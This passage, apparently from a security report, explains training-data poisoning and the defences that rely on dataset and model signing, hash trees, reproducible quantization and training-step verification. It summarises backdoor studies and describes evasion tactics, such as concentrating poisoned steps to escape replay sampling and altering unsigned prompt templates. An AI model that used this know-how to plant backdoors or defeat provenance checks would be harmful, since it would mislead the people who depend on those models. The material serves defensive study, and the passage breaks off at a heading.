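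In the first, Wikipedia would copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a bad edit made at a random time would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of being copied. An attacker who kept restoring the edit would have a higher chance.

The second remedy is to take a full snapshot, hold it back, and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about 10% of them uncorrected. Only trusted moderators should make the late corrections, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good material.

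Neither remedy works well for articles that few people read or for languages with few moderators. Both also depend on a moderator recognising a bad edit, which is doubtful if the edit looks reasonable to a person and affects only a model. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. In May 2025 the NSA guidance still described snapshots as taken at known times.

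### Pages that nobody has checked

Most text for training large language models comes from web crawls, in which software follows links and copies the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes such copies. A digest can prove that a trainer's copy is the same as Common Crawl's, but no moderator has read the pages, and there is no earlier, approved version of each one for comparison. A large change isn't suspicious in itself, because a legitimate website may replace all its text overnight.

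One alternative is to trust a caption or a claim only if it appears on many unrelated websites. This makes an attack harder, but it discards anything found on only one site, including much of what makes the web useful. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations unable to check crawled data themselves avoid using it until there is some infrastructure for establishing trust.

An attacker may not need to control a website to poison training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that public comment sections are a feasible way to insert text into crawled training data, so even a page from a reputable publisher can contain text from a stranger. A provenance record that gives only the domain would not distinguish the publisher's text from a commenter's.

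Developers filter crawled text before training, but mainly for quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests how this filtering handles material that people publish to spoil AI training data. A reproduction of the filters behind the StarCoder2 coding models kept 93.6% of the code from one such project, Poison Fountain, even though 66.5% of the code audited had defects. The filters behind FineWeb, a large public text dataset, kept only 3.0% of the pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of junk pages. The researchers then searched the released FineWeb and found one Nepenthes page, about as many as their reproduction had predicted.

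In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate poisoning in the datasets they searched. By 2026, a widely used dataset contained a page made to waste crawlers' time. One junk page will not harm a model, but published poisoning attacks passed the reproduced filters about as often as clean text did.

### How many bad documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) gives evidence that attackers need roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the model is. Researchers had usually expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which made the largest models seem safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language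 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random and meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

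For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They made up a share about 22 times as large (0.0035%) for the 600-million-parameter model, but the attack was no more successful on the smaller model.

The result also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

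Gibberish and language switching are narrow, easily measured behaviours, and a more useful backdoor might need many more documents. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the full process that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

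In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor could survive several stages of clean training in smaller models. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then trained the models on clean data to be agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. Standard capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

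With a weaker trigger, the largest model's rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. So ten times as many documents as in the 2025 experiment had only a slight effect on this more dangerous behaviour, although this result comes from a single training run. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the percentage of bad documents matters more.

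### What a limit on bad data should say

If a supplier promises that no more than 0.01% of a 260-billion-token dataset is bad, the dataset can still contain 26 million bad tokens. At the average document length in the 2025 experiment, that is about 15,000 documents, roughly 60 times the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. A fixed percentage also allows more bad documents as the dataset grows, while the number an attacker needs stays about the same.

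The same arithmetic applies to filters. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and a filter catches 97% of them, 300 get through. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall. Their most effective poison was ordinary prose with nothing obvious to search for.

Spot checks are little better. If the hiring company fine-tuned a language model on 100,000 old applications and 90 of them were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 40% chance of missing all of them. Even if the sample included one, the reviewer would still have to recognise that it was poisoned.

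The near-constant number does not hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes models favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, using fine-tuning data that doesn't openly mention it. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered in this attack, as 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data would help against it, but did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. A sensible limit would cover both the number of documents an outsider could have contributed and their share of the total.

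In the same experiment, none of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, including a filter based on exact knowledge of how the attack worked and another model that rewrote every answer. If inspection can't separate good records from bad ones, the company needs to know who supplied each record. It can then remove everything from a supplier it no longer trusts and retrain the model, without working out which records were poisoned.

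## Signing datasets and models

A company can drop a bad supplier's records only if it has a reliable list of who supplied what, and signatures make such a list hard to falsify. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free tool for signing models. Version 1.0 came out in April 2025, and by default it uses Sigstore, an open-source service for signing software. Sentry, a research system from Purdue University, signs datasets as well as models.

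### One signature, from digest to public log

A finished model is usually a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, another name for the model's parameters, and smaller ones hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Suppose the hiring company's training team signs such a folder, and another team has to check it before using the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the signing works:

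1. The tool computes a digest of every file.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. The engineer, or the automated training job, logs in through an identity provider such as Google. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly made public key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key, which nobody needs to keep afterwards.
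5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public, append-only log. The tool saves the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry next to the model.

The second team then runs the check:

1. The tool verifies the signature on the manifest and confirms from the log that the signer made it while the certificate was valid.
2. It compares the identity in the certificate with the one the team expects.
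3. It recomputes the digest of every file and compares it with the manifest. If any digest differs, the team does not load the model.

The other two steps give almost no protection without the identity check, because anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for their own email address. An attacker could alter the model, sign it under their own address and pass both steps.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as it exists and checking the signature just before loading the model from disk into memory. Someone could alter the files undetected before they are signed or between the check and loading.

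The public log is based on an idea from web security. After attackers broke into the certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011, engineers created public logs of web certificates so that website owners could spot certificates that others had obtained in their name. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that logs like these detect misuse but don't prevent it. If someone signs a model in the hiring company's name, the log will contain an entry that the company can't account for, but the company will notice it only if somebody there monitors the log. The log also makes it harder to give one customer a specially altered copy, because everyone can look up which version the publisher signed.

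The manifest protects only the files listed in it. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat templates and settings as editable. A template is text that software wraps around the user's input before passing it to a language model. If the hiring company signed only the weights, an attacker could add to the template an instruction to favour a certain certificate, and the signature would still verify. Signing every file and checking them all when the model runs stops the attack in that paper, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

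### Manifests for datasets

The OpenSSF format can list datasets in the same manifest as the weights and settings, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard mainly records where photos and videos came from, gives more detailed advice on datasets.

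A C2PA manifest for a photo can be stored inside the image file. Most training datasets are text or binary files with no place for a manifest, so C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* puts it in a separate file. This file lists each item's address and digest, much like the per-image digests that protect web datasets from later changes.

C2PA also suggests listing the training, test and evaluation sets separately. If the hiring company signed these lists before training, an auditor could confirm that the training and test sets shared no identical applications, and that nobody had moved difficult applications out of the test set after seeing the results.

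At 32 bytes per digest, such a list for a billion records takes up 32 gigabytes, and anyone checking one record against the signature on the list needs all of it.

### Checking one record with a hash tree

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this problem by combining digests in pairs until only one is left. Suppose the company has eight applications. It computes a digest for each, then joins the digests of applications 1 and 2 and computes the digest of the result. It does the same for the other three pairs, which leaves four digests. It combines those into two, and then into one, called the root. The company signs the root.

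If someone changes record 3, these digests change:

| Level | Digests at this level | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single records | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 3–4 |
| Groups of four | 1–4, 5–8 | 1–4 |
| Root | 1–8 | 1–8 |

Only four of the 15 digests change, but one of them is the root, so the signature no longer matches.

To prove that record 3 belongs to the signed set, the company gives an auditor the record and three digests: those of record 4, pair 1–2 and group 5–8. The auditor computes the digest of record 3 and combines it with the digest of record 4 to get the digest of pair 3–4. Combining this with the digest of 1–2 gives that of 1–4, and combining that with the digest of 5–8 gives the root. If the result equals the signed root, the record was in the set. The auditor does not see any of the other seven applications.

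Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and therefore one digest to the proof. A proof for eight (2³) records needs three digests, and a proof for a billion (slightly less than 2³⁰) needs 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that model developers commit to their training data in this way, so that they can later prove whether an item was in the set without publishing the rest. To prove that a record is absent, developers can also sort the records by digest and show that the two that would sit on either side of it are next to each other in the tree. An applicant who had asked the company to erase an application could ask for such a proof. The proof would apply to the set that the company signed, but it would not show whether the company trained on that set.

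*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows that a signed tree may need to catch changes to only a few dozen records. Dahme used about 9,600 traffic recordings to train a small model to recognise vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made the model mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Overall accuracy was a poor way to detect the attack, because a model that called everything a car would have scored about 84%. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the attack was less subtle than it sounds.

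As a defence, Dahme proposes a hash tree in which each record's digest also covers its label. Changing a single label after signing alters the root, so the software will not start training.

### Adding and removing records with a lattice hash

The hash produced by a hash tree depends on the order of the records. This is inconvenient during training, because training software shuffles the records and often mixes those of several suppliers. Suppliers also add and withdraw records. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) therefore uses a lattice hash for datasets, which turns each record into a row of numbers and adds the rows together modulo a fixed number.

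In a toy version, each record's digest has three digits, and digests are added one position at a time, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Three records with the digests 3-7-2, 5-5-9 and 8-1-4 give the dataset the digest 6-3-5. To remove the second record, the company subtracts its digits in the same way and gets 1-8-6. Adding the first and third digests gives the same result. With a billion records, the company would still need only one subtraction per digit. Sentry's real digests have 32 numbers, each between 0 and 65,535.

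The total doesn't depend on the order of the records, so they can be shuffled. Sentry keeps a separate total for each supplier as the records stream in, then compares it with the total that the supplier signed. If the two don't match, the company knows which supplier's data changed. The order of blocks in a model does matter, so Sentry includes each block's position in its digest.

Addition also lets an attacker who can change many records at once search for a combination of changes that cancel out in the total. Longer digests make this search harder. Sentry's digests are 64 bytes long, which looks short if an attacker can rewrite thousands of records. The lattice hash that Facebook engineers published in 2019 has digests of 2,048 bytes.

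Sentry's dataset check has two other weaknesses. First, each total is complete only after a full pass through the data, and the model trains during that pass. If the check fails, the company has to discard a model that learned from the altered records. Second, as Gan and Ghodsi describe it, an image's digest covers the pixels but not the label, so Dahme's 48 changed labels would pass the check. Including the label in each digest would fix this.

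### What Sentry's speedups mean

Engineers are likely to skip a slow check. Gan and Ghodsi found that computing the digest of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. That delay is tolerable once, but not every time a busy service loads a model. Sentry splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and computes many digests at once on a graphics processor (GPU), where the model has to be loaded anyway.

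The researchers ran Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. For comparison, they ran Sigstore's method with Python's standard hashing library on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX.

| Task | Speedup over the CPU |
|---|---|
| Digest of GPT2-XL, SHA3 hash function | 269 times |
| Digest of GPT2 (124 million parameters), SHA-256 hash function | 11 times |
| Time-critical part of checking a dataset | up to 180 times |
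| Whole data pipeline, 50,000 small images | up to 27 times |
| Whole data pipeline, 40,000 short texts | up to 10 times |

A 269-fold speedup would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. But for SHA-256, the usual choice for signing models, the gain on this GPU was at most 30-fold, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The CPU baseline is also rather weak, because it hashes the model in one long sequence and leaves most of the 64 cores idle. CoSAI describes hashing separate files, or parts of large files, in parallel. A CPU version that did this would probably narrow the gap.

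For datasets, the 10-fold and 27-fold gains are closer to what a user would notice, because they include loading and preparing the data. Part of these gains comes from moving the preparation to the GPU as well, so the share of time spent on checking is more informative. With small batches, checking took 41% of the CPU pipeline's time for images and 76% for text, compared with 13% and 5% of Sentry's. With shares that low, a company could reasonably check its data in every training run. The tests don't show whether this holds for the much larger models now in use, since GPT2-XL takes up under nine gigabytes and fits on a single GPU.

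Sentry's threat model covers tampering at any point before the data or model reaches the GPU's memory. The attacker may intercept a download, change files on the user's disk or take over the site that hosts the data or model. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signing and verifying computers are secure, as is the system that issues keys and certificates. The threat model excludes attackers who control the signer's computer and those who alter the model after it has loaded.

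### Three kinds of signed claim

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a signature can support. For the hiring company, they might look like this:

- **Integrity:** this model has this digest.
- **Provenance:** we made this model by running this training program on these applications.
- **Property:** this model ranked 80% of the test applications correctly.

Each claim also names the person or organisation making it. How much a verifier can check beyond the signature depends on the kind of claim. Integrity is the easiest to check, since anyone with the files can recompute the digest. Anyone with the model and the test data can check a property claim, though a good score on one test may be a poor guide to how the model will perform on next year's applicants. Provenance is the hardest to check, because repeating the training requires the data, the program and a lot of computing power,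 and might still not produce an identical model. Most verifiers therefore have to trust the signer about provenance.

If a signer turns out to have lied, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less in future. This gives a large vendor a reason to be honest, but it does little for applicants the model has already rejected, or against a vendor that can start again under another name.

### Stolen keys and insiders

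A company that uses one signing key for years has to protect it from theft that whole time. Sigstore's short-lived certificates mostly remove this risk, but attackers can steal the signer's login instead. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. An attacker could have used them to upload malicious models from other people's accounts.

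Signing might not have helped. OpenSSF proposes that sites like Hugging Face sign each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site. This would make signing almost effortless, but someone using a stolen account would also get a valid signature. The real owner would have to notice the unexpected entry in the log.

Insiders are harder to stop because some of them have authorised access. In October 2024, news organisations reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model. Someone in that position could alter a model after training but before anyone signs it. CoSAI proposes signing at the end of training and again at publication, so that comparing the two manifests reveals any change in between. Signing twice does not help if the insider interferes with the training itself.

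The public log would not stop a rogue insider who is allowed to sign from releasing models in the company's name, although Sigstore's announcement suggests that it prevents insiders from doing this. The log would record the insider's signature, but the signature would look like any other. Requiring two people to sign before a model goes live would be better protection, because one insider could not meet that requirement alone.

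### Signatures that quantum computers can't forge

Sigstore's default ECDSA signatures are among those that a future quantum computer could forge. An attacker could save a signed manifest today and later forge a different one that appears to come from the same signer. Hash trees are safer because a quantum computer would weaken SHA-256 but not break it.

*Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes Sigstore's preparations for new signature methods. Sigstore's developers originally built one signature method into most of the system, because letting users choose has caused serious failures elsewhere. For example, some web login software accepted tokens that were marked as unsigned in their own header, so anyone could forge one. Sigstore now offers a fixed list of approved algorithm combinations, and an organisation's settings, rather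 than the signed file, determine which ones it accepts. Trail of Bits also implemented two quantum-resistant methods, ML-DSA and LMS.

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones. According to OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026), an ECDSA signature is about 70 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-65, a common version of ML-DSA, is 3,309 bytes. The extra size is negligible next to a model of several gigabytes, but a public log has to store and send out a huge number of signatures. Transparency.dev's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a redesign of Sigstore that puts the log at the centre and simplifies the steps around it.

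The log also needs new signatures. A dishonest operator could show different people different histories of the log, so independent witnesses sign the version they have seen. Transparency.dev warns that nobody could rely on witnesses to expose this if an attacker could forge their signatures. Its developers have added ML-DSA signatures to Tessera, their software for running logs.

### How many publishers sign

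NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature protects customers from later tampering but can't rule out changes between training and signing. IBM signs models in its Granite family but calls the feature experimental.

Customers still have to check these signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking remains manual when servers download models, although an add-on for Kubernetes, a popular system for running software on many computers, can automate it.

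The best comparison of signing rates predates the OpenSSF tool. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured how often people signed what they uploaded in 2023, and how many of the signatures were valid:

| Site | Signing | Uploads signed | Signatures valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java software) | Mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (packaged applications) | Optional, with its own tool | 1.0% | 100% |
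| PyPI (Python software) | Optional, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes to models, and the site accepted 296 of those signatures as valid. Docker Hub's tool checks each signature when creating it, so nobody can upload an invalid one. The comparison suggests that people sign when they have to, and sign correctly when a tool does it for them. Voluntary signing can be more common among programmers. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion changes to public code.

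Nobody seems to have measured how often people sign datasets. The registry comparison left out the datasets on Hugging Face, and *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) still described dataset signatures as a next step. The rate is probably very low, because most publishers don't even name their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 136,890 (7.1%) declared any training dataset in their metadata, while 29.6% named the model they were adapted from.

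These declarations are also unsigned, and a publisher can enter anything. *modelDNA* (2026) describes Hugging Face's records of which model came from which as almost entirely an honour system. Its software compares small samples of two models' weights to test whether one descends from the other, even if the publisher declared nothing. It can't identify the training data, so a user of the other 92.9% of models in the audit would usually not know which dataset's signature to look for.

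## Proving that the signed data produced the model in use

Even if a vendor names its training data, and both the dataset and the model have valid signatures, the hiring company can't tell whether the vendor trained the model on that dataset. The company may also be running a different file from the one the vendor signed, because people often compress a large language model after its release so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Checking the compression is easier than checking the training, because compressing a model takes far less computing.

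### Why the same compression can give different files

A released model usually stores each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization replaces these numbers with shorter codes, often of about four bits. The popular program llama.cpp, which uses the GGUF file format, divides the weights into small blocks and searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block. With a scale of 0.05, the code 7 stands for 0.35, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.35. Publishers can also supply an importance matrix, a table of statistics from running the model on sample text, so that errors in important weights count for more.

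The search depends on how the computer rounds. Many processors can compute a × b + c in one operation and round only at the end, instead of after both the multiplication and the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the computer first rounds the product to 5.61, and 0.0088 if it doesn't. Which method the computer uses depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. When two scales are almost equally good, this small difference can change which one the search selects, and that changes the codes in the block. The model works about as well either way, but the file has a different digest.

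Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, compressed one model into four formats on an Apple computer and on a Linux PC. With default settings, three of the four formats differed between the two machines. When they turned off the combined operation, all four matched across the machines. The change raised the model's perplexity by 0.06%, within the margin of error.

### An audit of 198 compressed models

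Liu and Tsai then examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF model weights, and none of the other 198 contained enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit. By comparison, independent rebuilders can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

All 198 lacked a record of the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and rounding setting. GGUF has no field for this information, so a score of zero was almost inevitable. The researchers also searched the model cards, where publishers describe their models. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, and one gave some of the build settings. The source weights and any importance matrix were public for 148 repositories, or 111 if the repository itself has to supply the source weights.

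Some of these files can still be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai tried with eight files from four repositories, all from one publisher that discloses more than most. They reproduced one file using only what the model cards disclosed. They then supplied the missing rounding setting and the publisher's recipe, which lists the parts of the model that keep a higher precision. With both, the weights in seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on the Linux PC. That machine already avoided the combined operation by default, so the recipe made the difference there.

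On the Apple computer, five of the eight files matched. Two of the other three differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The third failed to match on both machines. It came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it is built on, and the best attempt reproduced 170 of the file's 339 weight arrays.

The researchers recomputed the importance matrix from the same text the publisher had used, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. A publisher therefore has to release the matrix itself and include its digest in the signed record.

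### What rebuilding can and can't detect

An exact match shows that the compressed file came from the stated source weights, so requiring one would reveal whether someone altered the model during compression. Accepting a near match is much riskier. Liu and Tsai estimate that if a verifier allows for unknown build settings, an attacker could make almost two million small changes to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and stay within the tolerance. They also made a targeted change within the tolerance that led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

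Rebuilding a quantized model can't detect an attack that is already in the source weights. In 2025, researchers showed how to prepare weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. A faithful rebuild from such weights reproduces the bad behaviour exactly. A match between the rebuilt and published models also doesn't show that the publisher chose harmless text for the importance matrix.

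The hiring company's simplest option is to download the signed, full-precision weights and quantize them itself. It then doesn't have to trust whoever published a compressed copy, but it is still exposed to maliciously prepared source weights.

### A signed record of every training step

In practice, an auditor can rarely repeat the whole training of a large language model, but can check some of its many small steps without repeating the rest. In each step, the software reads a batch of examples and adjusts the weights.

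Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that records every step and replays a random sample. For each step, it does the following:

1. It records a digest of the batch, a short sketch of the current weights, and a digest of the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps between steps.
2. After the step, it records a sketch of the new weights and a digest of the new state.
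3. It derives a random number from the record so far to decide whether to replay the step. The results are already in the record by then, so the trainer can't cheat only on steps that will escape a replay.
4. If the step is selected, it restores the earlier weights and state, runs the declared training program on the same batch, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a digest of the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

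The replays happen during training, on the trainer's own machine. Afterwards, an outside verifier, who does not need to train anything, checks the signatures and replay results and confirms that each step began with the weights the previous step produced. The verifier also computes a sketch of the finished model and looks for it in the record.

The sketch is a set of weighted sums. For example, if three weights are 3, 5 and 2 and the multipliers are 4, −1 and 2, the sum is 12 − 5 + 4 = 11. Changing any one weight changes the sum, but an attacker could change two weights so that the effects cancel out. With 100 sums for each row of weights, the attacker would have to change at least 101 weights in the same row to keep every sum the same. A change spread over that many weights is easier to catch in a replay. The sketch is fast enough to compute at every step.

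The record also contains fingerprints of every short passage in each batch, so a verifier can check whether a particular text was used in training. The verifier can therefore confirm that an erased application is missing from the data the model was trained on, whereas a hash tree can show only that it is missing from the signed dataset. The fingerprints match only exact copies, so the check would miss a reworded version.

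The record starts with the model's initial weights. If the company fine-tunes somebody else's model, the record covers only the fine-tuning, and a backdoor already in the model would not cause any of the checks to fail.

### The overhead and the trusted program

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is low enough for a company fine-tuning a small language model. Liu and Sharma did not measure the overhead for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger.

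The main weakness is that the record comes from a program running on a computer that the trainer controls. The program holds the signing keys, and its code is deliberately hard to read. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't extract this code, change it or imitate it, which they call an engineering assumption. A trainer who did any of these could sign a false record, and replaying more steps would not help.

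The program has not had a professional security audit. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a valid record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the program would withstand a skilled team with months to work and a commercial reason to cheat.

### How many steps to replay

Even if the program is secure, random replays can miss false steps. If a share f of the steps is false and the system replays n random steps, the chance of finding at least one false step is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of steps false and 300 replays, that chance is about 95%, whether the run has 30,000 steps or 3 million.

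The chance falls quickly when only a handful of steps are false. If 10 steps in a run of 100,000 are false, 300 replays have only a 3% chance of finding one. Poisoning may need no more than a handful, because 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor and a single batch can contain hundreds of documents. The table shows how a trainer could hide 250 undeclared documents from a system that replays 1% of steps:

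| Undeclared documents per false step | False steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 92% |
| 10 | 25 | 22% |
| 50 | 5 | 5% |
| 250 | 1 | 1% |

The system would have to replay about 45% of the run to have a 95% chance of catching five false steps. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of tampering on the scale that poisoning requires, but they spread the tampering evenly over the run. A trainer who knows how the system works would concentrate it in a few steps. Poisoning might work less well that way, so the 1% in the last row may overstate the danger. Still, the reported detection rates can't be assumed to hold against an attacker who adapts.

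Replaying the training, like checking signatures, can't detect data that a supplier poisoned before signing it. But the training record would help an investigator find out later which training steps used that supplier's data.

Other systems have outsiders replay the training instead of relying on a program on the trainer's machine. In *SciCheck* (2026), another scientist reruns randomly chosen segments from saved checkpoints. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee does this on its own hardware. This brings back the rounding problem, because different processors can give slightly different results for the same step even when the trainer is honest. The verifiers have to allow some tolerance, and an attacker may be able to hide small changes within it.

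### Proving every step with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation is correct without revealing the private data or weights. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that hides the data and weights but prevents the trainer from changing them later. Software then turns the computation into equations, and the trainer answers random challenges that are almost impossible to pass unless all the equations hold. One common technique checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, halving the number of terms each round.

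A proof that covers the whole training run fails if even one step is false. It doesn't rely on sampling steps or on trusting a program on the trainer's machine. The difficulty is the amount of computation it requires. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it is long, often random, and carries information from each step to the next.

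Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give current figures for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would therefore take 34 to 69 hours, compared with a few minutes for the training. Checking the proofs can also be slow. In the LoRA system that Xia and colleagues measured, it took 14% to 31% as long as producing them.

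*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter time of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into one, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check, and ties it to a commitment to the dataset. This links the data to the model, which the signatures do not do. But Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so it is hard to tell how much faster the system is. The proofs also require simplified arithmetic, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

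Proving ordinary training, which changes all the weights, is harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model small by today's standards. Their method avoids this problem by proving a result of the training instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test.

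Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately. Together, these took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the time does not depend on how long the model was trained. A vendor could use such a proof to show the hiring company how well a secret model ranks the auditor's test applications. The proof would not show what data the vendor had used, and it would not reveal a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test applications.

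A method that needs less computation uses special processors that can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but everyone who relies on the statement has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the protected area.

### Bills of materials

Most buyers will get much less than a proof, such as a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including datasets, earlier models, software and licences. Guidance from the G7 (2026), which national cybersecurity agencies wrote with the European Commission, sets out the minimum contents of such a list. France's agency, ANSSI, announced the guidance on 13 May in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, as CyberScoop reported.

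Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of such a list software could fill in from public information. They used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset. That is still far more than the 7.1% in the audit of 1.9 million models, probably in part because publishers describe popular models more carefully.

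The field for information about training was empty in all 97,940 lists. Six other fields about the models were also empty in every list, so the tool may have missed some information that publishers had provided. Almost every list had a description of the model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

Even a complete bill of materials records only claims, and signing it doesn't make them true. It is most useful after something has gone wrong. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, the hiring company can search its bills of materials for models recorded as trained on that dataset and stop using them while it investigates. The search will miss any model whose publisher left the dataset field blank.

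## Experiments on detecting drift

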